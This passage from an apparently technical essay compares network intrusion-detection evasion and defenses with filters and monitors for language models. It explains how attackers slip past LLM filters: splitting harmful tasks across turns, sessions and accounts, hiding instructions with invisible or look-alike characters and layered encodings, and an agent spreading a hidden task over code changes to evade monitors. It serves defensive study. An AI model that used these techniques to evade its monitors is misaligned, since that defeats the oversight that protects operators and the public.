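Snort's source code is public, so Cheng and colleagues could find out why Snort failed. It put the bytes in the right order but passed them to its matching engine in separate stretches. Lack of memory was not the cause, because the researchers had removed Snort's memory limits for reassembly. The rule required four strings, and with 3-byte segments, all four were in a single 484-byte stretch. With 2-byte segments, the stretch was only 269 bytes and ended before the last two strings. In another test, a rule required at least 100 bytes after a certain command, but Snort passed the engine only 82 bytes in all.

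Reassembly still left boundaries within the rebuilt stream. An attack can straddle two stretches of that stream just as it can straddle two packets, and the monitor's developers may not notice the problem because ordinary traffic seldom produces such short stretches. The two commercial systems may have failed for a different reason, but Cheng and colleagues could not inspect their code to find out.

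Some researchers have tried to avoid reassembly. Cheng and colleagues review algorithms that cut each signature into short pieces and look for the pieces in separate packets. These algorithms need less memory, but they fail if the attacker also rewrites the text of the attack.

### Filters that read one message at a time

Many LLM filters are stateless, meaning they score each message without a record of earlier ones. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a decomposition attack as a series of requests that together achieve a harmful goal although no single request does. If each request is one a harmless user might send, a stateless filter can catch the series only by flagging harmless users too. Adjusting the filter's threshold doesn't help, just as a better signature would not have helped a monitor that read `/bin` and `/sh` separately.

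The filter has an easier job than a NIDS in one respect. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so a chat application usually resends the whole conversation at every turn. Corll (2026) notes in *Peak + Accumulation* that a filter between the application and the model therefore has the full history available. The filter doesn't have to store the conversation, and it can start partway through without missing earlier messages. A filter that reads only the latest message ignores text that the model will read, as does a filter that stops after 512 tokens.

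Long documents raise the same problem Snort had with its stretches. If the operator cuts a document into segments that fit the filter's window, an injected instruction may begin in one segment and end in the next. Overlapping the segments partly solves this, because if neighboring segments share *k* tokens, any passage of up to *k* tokens appears whole in at least one of them. For the 20,000-token input in the earlier example, an overlap of 128 tokens raises the number of 512-token segments from 40 to 52, and each extra segment adds another chance of a false alarm. Overlap also doesn't help when the parts of an instruction are pages apart.

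Filtering of retrieved passages can have the same weakness. A retrieval system usually stores documents as short passages and puts several of them into the model's context together. If the filter checks each passage only when the operator adds it to the database, it never checks the combination that the model receives. An operator can avoid this by filtering the assembled prompt, if it fits in the filter's context window.

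Agent memory creates a problem similar to the timeout problem. Some agents save notes in one session and load them in a later one. If the filter deletes its records when a session ends, the agent may still have the first part of an attack when the second part arrives, after the filter has discarded it. The operator would have to rescan the saved notes together with the new text whenever the agent loads them.

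Published tests of filters with memory mostly use conversations and agent records. The argument about documents, retrieved passages and saved notes is based on how these systems are built, and the detection rates below may not apply to these sources.

### Adding up evidence over a conversation

The defense that takes the least compute is to keep a running score. Corll's filter checks each user message and tool output against string patterns in several weighted categories and adds up the weights of the categories that match. It then has to combine the scores of all the turns into one.

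Averaging seems the natural way to do this, but Corll shows why it can't work. If every turn scores *s*, then any weighted average of the turns is also *s*, however long the conversation. With a threshold of 0.7, a conversation in which all twenty turns score 0.5 passes, although twenty suspicious turns are surely worse than one. Corll's formula instead starts from the highest score and adds to it:

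score = peak + 0.45 × (share of turns that match) + 0.15 × (number of categories matched − 1)

The filter adds bonuses if the scores rise over several turns or the user keeps sending nearly the same message, caps the total at 1, and blocks the request if the total reaches 0.7. Four turns that each score 0.5 in a single category now give 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and the filter blocks them. If one turn in four scores 0.3, the total is 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25, or about 0.41, and the request passes. Statisticians use the same principle to detect a change in a series of measurements, by adding up small deviations until the sum is too large to be chance.

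The filter caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.20%). It needs no language model, which Corll estimates would add 100 to 500 milliseconds to each request.

The detection rate probably overstates how well the filter works. Corll found no public collection of multi-turn prompt injections and therefore assembled nearly all the test attacks from sentences in the same categories that the filter's patterns look for. The attacks also seem to have been unusually uniform. When Corll raised the weight on persistence from 0.375 to 0.4, the share caught rose from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a whole group of attacks had been scoring just under the threshold. Real attacks would be unlikely to cluster like that. The filter caught nothing in two other collections, in which the attackers used innocuous wording, because adding up scores helps only if the individual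 turns score above zero.

An embedding filter can give some weight to turns that match no pattern. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, convert each user message into an embedding and feed the embeddings one by one into a recurrent neural network. This kind of network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at each step:

*h*ₜ = (1 − *z*ₜ) *h*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ *c*ₜ

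Here *h*ₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous message, *c*ₜ is a candidate state computed from the old state and the new message, and *z*ₜ holds values between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state to replace. The network computes *z*ₜ for each message and learns from examples what to forget, whereas the designer of a NIDS has to pick a timeout. A classifier then scores the new state together with the embedding of the latest message, so that a long harmless history doesn't hide a single blatant attack.

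This design is meant to avoid rereading earlier messages. Unless it can reuse earlier computation, a filter that reads the whole conversation at every turn processes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 turns over a conversation of *n* turns. For the longest conversation in the DeepContext tests, which had 49 turns, that is 25 times as much text as reading each turn once, assuming the turns are equally long. Reading only the last few turns takes less computation, but Albrethsen and colleagues point out that an attack can outlast any fixed window. DeepContext's state stays the same size throughout the conversation. It takes up about 12 kilobytes per conversation at the numerical precision used in training, and the filter adds less than 20 milliseconds per turn on a modest graphics processor.

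Albrethsen and colleagues tested the filter on 210 jailbreaks spread over several turns and 800 harmless conversations. It reached an F1 score of 0.84, against 0.67 for both Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Granite Guardian, an open-weight filter from IBM. F1 is the harmonic mean of the true-positive rate and precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks. The gap is large, but the developers ran the comparison themselves and took some test conversations from collections they had also used for training. The jailbreaks were also longer than the harmless conversations, with a median of seven turns against four. A filter that tracks the whole conversation could score well partly by learning that long conversations are suspicious, which a filter that reads single turns can't do.

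### Judging the whole conversation

A general-purpose model can read the entire history and judge it directly. Pramod and colleagues measured what this adds, using 582 harmful tasks that a user had split into three to thirteen requests. Nearly every task had a harmless counterpart. They also tested prompt injections that reached an agent through its tools. The table shows results for three monitors, all using Gemma 4 26B, with thresholds that kept false positives to at most 10%.

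| What the monitor reads and judges | Divided tasks caught | Divided tasks flagged at the right time | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% |
| The whole conversation, judging the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% | no usable threshold |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% |

Reading the history cut the share of missed tasks from about a fifth to about a twentieth. The monitor without history still did fairly well, perhaps because it read the agent's messages rather than the user's. An agent's reply often reveals more about the purpose of a task than the user's request does. An input filter that reads only the user's latest message would lack this advantage.

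On injections, the monitor that judged the tasks together ranked a harmful record above a harmless one only 52% of the time, and its false-positive rate never fell below 63%. This is less alarming than it looks, because the benchmark's "harmless" records also contain an injection, which the agent ignores. A monitor that reacts to the injected text flags both kinds of record. If it flagged every record, about a third of its alarms would count as mistakes, but they would be correct for a filter meant to keep injected text away from the model. The result does show that a monitor can't tell whether an injection succeeded by looking for a harmful plan on the user's part, but can by looking at what the agent does.

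Timing is harder to get right. Pramod and colleagues credit a flag only if it comes between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the goal. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often on harmless preparatory steps. Whether early flags are a problem depends on the filter. A filter that blocks requests should act before the agent does, and the second monitor in the table made most of its early flags on the user message immediately before the agent's first harmful step. But a filter that blocks harmless preparation will also stop people who would never have gone on to do harm.

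One limitation of all these figures is that the same Gemma model wrote every conversation and served as the monitor, although the main patterns held with monitors from other developers. Another is that a false-positive rate of 10% is far too high for a filter that blocks traffic automatically.

Giving a model more history doesn't always help, because even with the whole record it may fail to connect the parts of an attack. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an agent hid a task by spreading it over several proposed code changes. Monitors that only received more of the history missed the task, and only one that kept a running record of anything suspicious caught it.

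### Requests that carry no sequence numbers

A TCP receiver needs the sequence number in each segment to rebuild the stream, so an attack would fail if the attacker left the numbers out. A monitor can therefore count on having the information it needs to join the pieces.

Something similar holds when the protected model combines the parts of an attack. Turns of a conversation, retrieved passages and saved notes must all reach the same context to have a joint effect, and the operator can show the filter that context. But when the parts arrive through separate accounts, the attacker collects the answers and combines them outside the model, so the requests need not carry any sign that they belong together.

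Attackers already spread attacks over several sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) cites a campaign against about thirty targets that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which the attackers gave Claude Code small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic recognized the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions. In the paper's experiments, a monitor that read one session at a time caught only about 20% of attacks divided among accounts.

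Their defense has to estimate which requests are related. A standard monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then computes an embedding of the request with its context and compares it with the centers of existing clusters, which are groups of similar requests from all accounts. If no center is close enough, the request starts a new cluster. This is faster than comparing the request with every earlier one, because the number of requests keeps growing while the number of clusters stays much smaller. A language model reviews the most suspicious requests in a cluster together, but only if the new request looks suspicious on its own or the cluster contains enough evidence from other sessions. The defense adds almost no delay for about 99% of requests.

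Brown and colleagues hid attacks on security exercises in ordinary traffic from coding agents and web chats. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of attacks and interrupted 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations, while the standard monitor caught 75.0% and interrupted 2.72%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the standard monitor caught 55% when each interrupted 1.47% of harmless conversations, or about 400 in a stream with 27,200 of them.

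The improvement is modest, and as traffic grows, the monitor has to interrupt a larger share of harmless conversations to catch the same share of attacks. To catch 85.0% of attacks in the larger stream, the clustering monitor had to interrupt 4.30% of harmless conversations. TCP reassembly doesn't have this problem, because extra connections take up a monitor's memory without making it less certain which segments belong to which stream. With clustering, each additional harmless request might resemble part of an attack, and two engineers with the same ordinary problem may look as closely related as two accounts run by one attacker.

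Six testers with full access to the monitor then attacked it for two months. They found that related requests could end up in neighboring clusters, which delayed the review, so Brown and colleagues made the monitor consult several clusters at once. Ambiguous requests also stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false alarms, a fault a NIDS designer would recognize, and the developers had to limit which ones the reviewing model received. The testers also found that the monitor had the unexpected benefit of grouping different versions of the same jailbreak. People who develop a jailbreak tend to try many similar versions, often from different accounts.

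Only the company that runs the model can operate a monitor like this across all its accounts. A business that builds an application on someone else's model can compare its own users' requests, but it cannot see related requests sent to the same model through other applications.

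## Removing ambiguity before inspection

Reassembly puts the pieces of a message in order, but it doesn't settle which data to use when two pieces fill the same position with different data. Handley and colleagues discuss four ways to handle this kind of ambiguity in *Network Intrusion Detection*. An operator can rewrite the traffic so it has only one reading, give the monitor a description of how each end system behaves, have the monitor follow every possible reading, or run the detector on the end system itself. Each has a counterpart for language models.

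### Rewriting the traffic

A TCP sender repeats data that the receiver hasn't acknowledged, and an honest sender repeats it unchanged. In an example from *Network Intrusion Detection*, the attacker instead sends two different versions of each of four letters:

| Position | Sent first | Sent second | Version that reaches the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n | r | r |
| 2 | o | i | o |
| 3 | c | o | o |
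| 4 | t | e | t |

The attacker sets the packets' hop counters so that, of the two packets carrying versions of each letter, one expires between the monitor and the receiver. The receiver gets "root", the name of the administrator's account on Unix machines, while the monitor sees all eight packets. The monitor can't determine which packets arrive, or which version of each letter the receiver would keep if both did.

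A traffic normalizer is a device in the traffic's path that removes such ambiguities before the monitor reads anything. In this case it stores the first version of each letter and overwrites any later version that differs. Both packets for position 1 now carry an "n", so it doesn't matter which expires or which the operating system keeps. The monitor and the receiver both get "noct".

The normalizer keeps one version of the text and blocks the other, without working out which one the attacker wanted to deliver. It therefore needs no information about the receiving machine and doesn't have to recognize an attack.

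Another group had the same idea at about the same time and called its device a protocol scrubber. Handley and colleagues added a systematic search for ambiguities. For each field in the packet headers, they considered what values it could hold, how an attacker might exploit them, what a normalizer could do in response, and how that would affect legitimate connections. They identified 73 normalizations for four protocols and implemented 54 of them in a program called norm. Many are simple, such as discarding a packet with a wrong checksum or clearing a bit that the specification requires to be zero. They also recommended blanking the padding in one part of the header, although they knew of no attack that used it. They reasoned that a normalizer can stop an attack nobody has thought of by removing the freedom the attack would need.

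On a PC that cost less than $1,000 in 2001, norm processed about 101,000 packets a second from a recording of real traffic. This rate excludes the time needed to receive and send packets, because norm only moved them within memory. Handley and colleagues concluded that a version built into the operating system could keep up with a 100-megabit link in both directions. The rate fell to about 60,000 packets a second when they duplicated every TCP packet, which forced norm to compare the copies.

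Normalization changes a lot of benign traffic. In the recording of 100,000 packets, norm made 112,308 changes, mostly routine ones such as raising hop counters and clearing optional flags.

### What a normalizer breaks

Some of these changes cause problems for honest users. Network engineers use a tool called traceroute to find the route to a machine. It sends packets with deliberately small hop counters, so that the first router discards one packet and reports back, the second router discards the next, and so on. A normalizer that raises every low counter ensures that all packets reach the receiver, but it also breaks traceroute.

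Another normalization clears the flag that forbids routers from fragmenting a packet. This disables Path MTU Discovery, which senders use to find the largest packet a route can carry, and may slow connections. Handley and colleagues thought people underrated the long-term value of leaving protocols intact, so they made most normalizations optional and let each site decide.

They also found an ambiguity that no normalizer can remove. TCP lets a sender mark a position in the data as urgent. If the sender marks the "b" in "robot", the receiving program gets either "robot" or "root", depending on an option the program has set. Both readings are valid, and nothing in the traffic shows which one applies.

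### Unicode normalization

The closest counterpart for text is Unicode normalization, which replaces different encodings of the same text with a single standard one. *Data interference* (2025) explains that Unicode defines two kinds of equivalence between characters. Canonically equivalent characters should always look and behave the same, such as é written as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that share an abstract meaning but differ in appearance or behavior, such as the superscript ² and the ordinary 2.

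Unicode has four normalization forms based on these definitions. NFC combines letters with their accents, and NFD separates them. NFKC and NFKD do the same but also merge compatible characters, which loses information.

None of the four forms affects letters that merely look alike, because Unicode doesn't treat characters such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" as equivalent. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text that therefore first applies a separate table of look-alikes. The software then converts typographic quotation marks and dashes to plain ones, removes accents, deletes invisible formatting characters and merges repeated spaces. It does this only when the detector is in use, because normalizing the training texts would remove the disguised examples the detector can learn from.

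These steps are idempotent, meaning that running them a second time changes nothing, or *N*(*N*(*x*)) = *N*(*x*) for a normalizer *N*. Handley and colleagues checked norm for idempotence by feeding the program its own output. Without this property, a filter that normalized a text once and a tokenizer that normalized it again could end up with different versions.

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) used nine detectors of AI-written text to measure how much of the damage normalization can undo. These detectors depend on tokens in the same way as a trained input filter, though they don't look for attacks. When documents had invisible characters scattered through them, cleaning restored 97% of the documents byte for byte. Those characters had caused one detector to label 98.5% of human texts as AI-written, and cleaning reduced this to 1.0%. For text with look-alike letters, cleaning brought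 detection back to between 86% and 104% of its normal level.

A more complete table of look-alike characters gave worse results. A hand-picked table of 47 pairs replaced only 61.8% of the substituted characters, but it restored detection and caused no new false positives. Unicode's full list replaced 98.0%, but detection did not recover, and false positives on clean human text rose for four of the nine detectors. Unicode's list is meant for comparing strings, such as two names that a reader might confuse, and it maps some ordinary characters onto others. For example, it treats the digit 1 and the lowercase letter "l" as the same, which helps to spot a fake name but damages normal text.

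### The model must receive the inspected text

Normalization removes an ambiguity only if the model reads the normalized text. If a filter normalizes a copy, finds nothing wrong and lets the original through, it is like a monitor that reads "noct" while the end system receives "root". The traffic normalizer avoids this because the monitor and the end system both receive its output. The tool-output "firewall" in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also forwards only the cleaned text to the agent.

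An operator can break this rule without noticing. A model's developer can specify a normalization form in the tokenizer's configuration file, as the developers of the Qwen models do with NFC. According to *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (2026), three common programs for running models apply this setting and two others ignore it, so the same Korean text can become many more tokens in one program than in another. A developer who tests a filter with one program may see different results when the model runs in another. The operator can avoid this problem by normalizing the text once, when it enters the application, and giving that version to both the filter and the model.

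A private copy is still useful because the best text for matching is often not the best for reading. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that cleans up the text of scanned books, normalizes text at two levels. The gentle level applies NFC and preserves everything a reader can see, including accents, dashes and line breaks. The harsh level applies NFKC and flattens quotation marks, tabs and line breaks. The project uses the harsh version only to find repeated passages, and never stores it or shows it to readers.

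A filter could search a heavily normalized copy for known attacks in the same way, while the model received a lightly normalized one, but the filter would then be judging a text that the model never reads. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both the original and the normalized text, recording what normalization removed, and raising an alarm if the removed content includes control or invisible formatting characters. The filter then has more text to check, but it always checks the version the model receives.

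### Filters that delete instructions

Some filters rewrite text much more aggressively and try to remove the attack itself. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a model with eight billion parameters to do this. DataFilter receives the user's instruction *u* and the untrusted data *x*, and writes out a clean copy of the data for the main model. Training minimizes

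loss = −log *p*(*x*_clean | *u*, *x*)

which makes the correct clean copy as probable as possible. To create training examples, the researchers took about 19,000 ordinary pairs of instructions and data, and inserted an instruction from one pair into the data of another. They also included data without any injection, so that the model would learn to copy harmless text unchanged. Some examples broke off abruptly, because early versions of the filter tended to delete the injection and then make up an ending for the text.

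On the AgentDojo benchmark, with the older model GPT-4o as the agent, the most successful attack worked 42.5% of the time without a defense and 0.0% with DataFilter. Across three benchmarks, DataFilter reduced the average attack success rate from over 40% to about 2%, and performance on ordinary tasks by about 1%. These tests did not include attacks that a program had optimized against the filter, and Wang, Chen and colleagues write that the most advanced attacks of that kind can break every existing defense.

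Other filters delete text in smaller or larger units. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that removes instructions aimed at AI systems token by token, which cut attack success on AgentDojo from 34% to 3%. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) describes one that deletes whole sentences. It estimates which sentences in the user's request and the outside data imply or contradict one another, then deletes those that depart from the user's task, along with closely related neighbors. The paper reports that attack success fell to nearly zero.

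These filters resemble a normalizer because they output rewritten text instead of a verdict. But DataFilter has to classify each instruction it finds as part of an attack or not, and norm never has to do this for packets. DataFilter is therefore a detector that edits text based on its classifications, so it can miss attacks and delete harmless text.

DataFilter also takes more computation than a classifier of the same size, because it has to generate everything it keeps. For a harmless tool output of 20,000 tokens, it must write out all 20,000 before the main model has the full text. Deletion can also damage structured data. Filtering a tool's entire JSON output at once sometimes produced invalid JSON, so DataFilter takes the structure apart, filters each label and value separately, and puts it back together.

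### Learning how each end system behaves

A normalizer changes traffic for everyone, including people who use traceroute. In 2003, Shankar and Paxson proposed active mapping, which leaves traffic unchanged. Their system studies the network in advance and builds a profile of each machine's place in the network and how it handles ambiguous packets. The monitor then uses the receiver's profile to interpret packets as that machine would. In the notation used earlier, the monitor has a separate *M* for each machine, fitted to that machine's *E*.

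Snort's developers took a similar approach to overlapping fragments. In *Frag3 in CVS HEAD*, Roesch (2004) announced an experimental component that reassembled fragments the way their target would. Judy Novak published the policies for fragments in 2005, and she and Sturges published a paper on TCP in 2007. The two publications identified seven ways that operating systems reassembled overlapping fragments and six ways that they reassembled overlapping TCP segments. A policy has to specify which piece the machine favors when two overlap. According to Cisco's *Target-Based Defragmentation Policies*, that depends on the order in which the fragments arrive, their offsets, and where they begin and end relative to each other.

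Profiles can also reduce false alarms. A patent on the method, *Device, system and method for analysis of fragments in a fragment train*, gives the example of a Windows exploit sent to a Unix machine. A monitor with a profile of the target can ignore the exploit.

The difficulty is keeping the profiles accurate. Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025), in *Overlapping data in network protocols*, tested the nine ways in which two pieces can overlap, on four families of operating systems and three monitors. That makes 36 comparisons for each monitor and protocol. The table shows how many times the monitor and the operating system disagreed:

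| Monitor | IPv4 fragments | IPv6 fragments | TCP segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suricata | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Snort | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Zeek | 9 | 28 | 11 |

Snort and Suricata let the operator assign a profile to each address. They did better overall than Zeek, which always follows the same policy but can raise an alarm when pieces conflict. The profiles in Snort and Suricata still come from tests that Novak and Sturges published in 2005 and 2007. Operating systems have hardly changed how they treat overlapping TCP segments since then, and the TCP profiles still fit almost perfectly. However, Windows and Linux have changed how they treat IPv4 fragments.

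*Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, shows that a profile can be incomplete even when it's current. It tested 23 implementations with up to three overlapping pieces and found as many as 15 different behaviors for a single protocol. Snort and Suricata apply rules learned from pairs of pieces to longer series, but an implementation's handling of pairs correctly predicted its handling of three pieces for only 25 of the 61 combinations of implementation and protocol.

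Someone also has to assign the right profile to every address, even though addresses can move between machines and several machines can share one. Cisco's *IP Fragmentation Exploits* describes a partial remedy in which the monitor picks the profile automatically, using information about the target's operating system.

### Matching the filter to one model

For a language model, the equivalent of active mapping is to match the filter's tokenizer and context window to those of the protected model. This is much easier than mapping a network, because the same operator often controls both the filter and the model and can look up these settings in the model's configuration files.

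The operator can also change the end system to suit the monitor, which Paxson could not do. If the filter can read only 8,000 tokens at once, the application can limit the model's input to the same length. This is somewhat less convenient for users, but it ensures that the filter reads everything the model receives. A company can set this limit even if it rents the model from another provider.

Aubard and colleagues' measurements suggest that operators should repeat their comparisons after every change to the model or the software that runs it. They should also test settings together, because a filter that correctly handles long inputs and unusual characters separately may not handle them in combination. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends such "tokenizer parity tests" for invisible characters, direction marks and look-alike letters.

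### Following every reading

If a monitor can't determine which reading is right, it can track all of them, which Handley and colleagues call bifurcating analysis. Their example is a login over Telnet, an old protocol for typing commands to a remote machine. On some machines the backspace key erases the last character, and on others the delete key does. The monitor keeps two versions of what the user has typed, one for each possibility. One of the two is correct, however long the login takes. This method also works for "robot" and "root" if the receiving program keeps the same setting throughout the connection.

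The monitor has to follow only two versions because one unknown fact settles every ambiguity in the session. But in the earlier example with four letters, each letter is a separate unknown, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible readings, including "root", "nice", "rice" and "noct". Each additional letter takes the attacker one more pair of packets and doubles the monitor's work. With *n* such letters there are 2ⁿ readings, which is more than a billion for thirty letters.

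An LLM filter can similarly check several decodings of a text. Emails and web pages often contain passages in Base64, an encoding that writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A string rule finds nothing in such a passage, but a language model may be able to read it. The filter can decode the passage and check both versions.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) applies this idea to a scanner for agents that make payments. The existing scanner caught seven of ten kinds of disguise, partly caught one, and missed two. For text with several layers of encoding, the paper proposes decoding and scanning repeatedly until another round changes nothing. It leaves this as future work and did not test layered encodings.

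Repeated decoding avoids most of the exponential growth because an encoded passage usually fits only one decoder. In that case, a passage with *k* layers needs *k* + 1 scans. If *d* decoders fit at every layer, *k* rounds can produce up to *d*ᵏ results, so the filter needs a limit on the number of rounds. It also needs a limit on decoded size, since compressed data can expand enormously. Decoding can also create false leads. For example, the word "test" is valid Base64 and decodes to a few meaningless bytes that the filter must then check.

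No set of decoders can be complete, because a model may also follow an improvised code that a user explains in the prompt.

### Detecting on the end system

Detection software on the end system doesn't have to resolve these ambiguities, because the operating system already has. Handley and colleagues set this option aside because it amounts to giving up on network intrusion detection and requires installing and maintaining software on every machine.

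This objection has less force for language models, because one model on the operator's servers may handle all the traffic. The detector can read the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes at each layer as it processes each token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built such a detector at Anthropic to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is a linear probe, which computes

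*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations from all layers at the current token, *w* contains a learned weight for each activation, *b* is a learned constant, and σ converts the sum to a probability. During training, the researchers average the scores over 16 tokens before applying σ, so that one odd token doesn't get a whole conversation flagged.

A probe works from the model's processing of the final prompt, after every template and conversion, and has no tokenizer or context window of its own. In the earlier notation, *M* equals *E*, and neither has to be measured.

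The probe also adds almost no computation, because the model already computes the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 46 layers would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

On a collection of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, the probe did nearly as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Its errors also overlapped less with that classifier's than the errors of two separate classifiers overlapped with each other. Combining the probe and the classifier therefore caught more jailbreaks than either did alone. In the final system, the probe watches all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

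*z* = 0.55 *z*_probe + 0.45 *z*_classifier

This takes about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design that ran a classifier on every exchange. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability, and none of their methods got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

The earlier design used the model's answer as another kind of evidence about how the model had interpreted its input. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of the system, which judged inputs and outputs separately. Its successor judges each part of the answer together with the prompt, because the purpose of an obscure request often becomes clear once the model starts to respond. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the first version and 2 in 226,000 against its successor, a little less than half the rate. A passive NIDS that waits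 for the receiver's acknowledgment before inspecting data gains evidence in much the same way.

Probes also have drawbacks. The Anthropic probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifier did. A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so a new model needs a new probe. Companies that use a model through another provider's servers usually can't access the activations. The probe also produces its score only after the model has begun to process the text, so it can stop an answer or an agent's action only if the surrounding software waits for the score.

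### Code, other languages and quotations

Rewriting text has costs that resemble the loss of traceroute, and they fall mainly on people whose text looks unusual to the filter's developers.

Normalization can damage code and formulas. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, replacing every run of spaces with a single space restored detection to between 90% and 100% of its normal level for all nine detectors. But Python uses indentation to group lines, so the same step would break many Python programs. NFKC also turns x² into x2, which changes the meaning of a formula. A coding agent that reads a normalized file and saves it may make such changes permanent.

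Normalization loses more information in other languages than in English. Thai, Khmer, Myanmar and Japanese have no visible spaces between words, and the invisible zero-width space can mark where a word or line may break. *Institutional Books* deletes it because the software that reads scanned pages inserts it inconsistently. Persian uses another invisible character inside ordinary words. *DeBERTa-ConPara* deletes all such characters and also strips accents, which distinguish many Vietnamese words. Replacing Cyrillic letters with similar Latin ones would garble ordinary Russian unless the operator limited this to words that mix the two alphabets.

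Filters that delete instructions have trouble with text that legitimately contains them. Wang, Chen and colleagues give the example of an email containing a to-do list, in which nearly every line is a command. They pass DataFilter the user's request so it can keep commands relevant to the task.

The sanitizer in *VIGIL* (2026), which is unrelated to the Vigil package described earlier, uses a blunter rule for the descriptions of an agent's tools. It keeps the core description and structured entries, such as those for parameters, but deletes any other sentence containing words such as "must", "should" or "please". It would delete a sentence like "You must log in before using this tool", and the agent might then use the tool incorrectly. If a user asked for an explanation of a suspicious email, a similar filter could remove the sentence that made it suspicious.

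Users usually notice when a filter blocks a message, but if it silently deletes a sentence, the model may answer confidently from an incomplete document, and neither the user nor the operator has any reason to suspect it. A record of what the filter removed would at least let the operator find the cause later. Operators can also follow the example of norm's optional settings by applying NFC normalization to everything and reserving harsher changes for text where they do little damage, such as tool names.

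### Encoding and meaning

A normalizer needs a rule for which inputs count as the same. The Unicode standard defines the two encodings of é as equivalent, so software can replace either with the other, whatever word it appears in. No standard defines which sentences have the same meaning, or which one should represent the rest. An attacker can reword a request in many ways, and each version is already correctly encoded, so normalizing the encoding does not make them match.

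*Attacking Only Half the Data* shows this limit. When a disguise swapped words as well as letters, cleaning restored detection to only 16% to 91% of normal, depending on the detector. Cleaning repaired the letters but could not recover the original words.

Even identical sentences can require different treatment. "Send the report to Anna by Friday" is harmless in a list of tasks that the user wants summarized, but it may be an attack on a web page that an agent has opened for some other purpose. A rule about characters can't separate the two cases, because they differ in who wrote the sentence and what the user asked for.

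Handley and colleagues confined their normalizer to the lower layers of the network because they could not know how every application would interpret its data. The "b" in "robot", marked as urgent data, was one case where that interpretation affected the layer below, but in a prompt interpretation matters almost everywhere. Normalization can ensure that the filter and the model receive the same text, but the filter still has to determine whether that text is an attack.

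## Matching known attacks with rules, strings and embeddings

The most direct way to recognize an attack is to compare new input with known attacks. Snort and most of its rivals worked this way, and string rules and embedding filters for language models still do. How well it works depends on what the stored pattern describes. Network security rule writers first described the text of particular attacks, but attackers could change that text, so rule writers learned to describe something attackers could not change.

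A vulnerability is a bug that lets an attacker make software do something its developers never intended, and an exploit is an input that triggers the bug. One vulnerability usually allows many exploits. An exploit signature describes text from one exploit, while a vulnerability signature describes what every exploit of the bug must have in common.

Early rules were mostly exploit signatures, partly because customers wanted a rule as soon as an attack became public, and the quickest rule to write was one that matched the published exploit. A broader rule takes longer to write and may also match normal traffic.

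### Testing rules with mutated exploits

In *Testing Network-based Intrusion Detection Signatures Using Mutant Exploits*, Vigna, Robertson and Balzarotti (2004) measured how easily variants of an exploit escaped the rules of the time. They wrote a program that takes a working exploit and produces altered versions that should still work. Some alterations changed how packets carried the attack. Others added unusual characters that a server tolerates, or rewrote the attack code itself. A random seed determined each combination of changes, so they could reproduce any variant.

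Altering an exploit can break it, and a monitor's failure to flag a broken exploit is not a detection error. The program therefore checked whether each attack had succeeded, for example by having the attack create a file on the target machine, and the researchers discarded the attacks that failed. Ptacek and Newsham's control machine had served the same purpose.

Vigna and colleagues ran ten published exploits for web, email, file-transfer and other servers against vulnerable machines while Snort 2.1.2 and the commercial product RealSecure 7.0 monitored the network with every signature enabled. A program that generated variants of each exploit could produce from about a hundred to several hundred thousand, depending on the exploit, and stopped as soon as one escaped detection.

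Both systems detected all ten original exploits. Variants of six escaped Snort, and variants of nine escaped RealSecure. Vigna and colleagues warn against ranking the two products on these figures, because the program tried only some of the possible variants. For the same reason, Snort may have had undiscovered gaps in its rules for the other four exploits. The testing firm NSS had recently tried many of the same techniques by hand on similar versions of both products and concluded that they were quite resistant to evasion, but an automated search could try far more combinations.

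Several of these failures came from the kind of mismatch that Ptacek and Newsham described, rather than from narrow rules. The server accepted a slightly malformed request that the monitor discarded. Even a correct rule can fail if the software misreads the input. One Snort rule correctly described a buffer overflow, in which a program reserves a fixed amount of memory for a value and writes past the end if the value is too long. Snort raised an alarm when the sender announced a value longer than 255 characters, but it read only the first few digits of the announced length, so leading zeros hid how large the number was.

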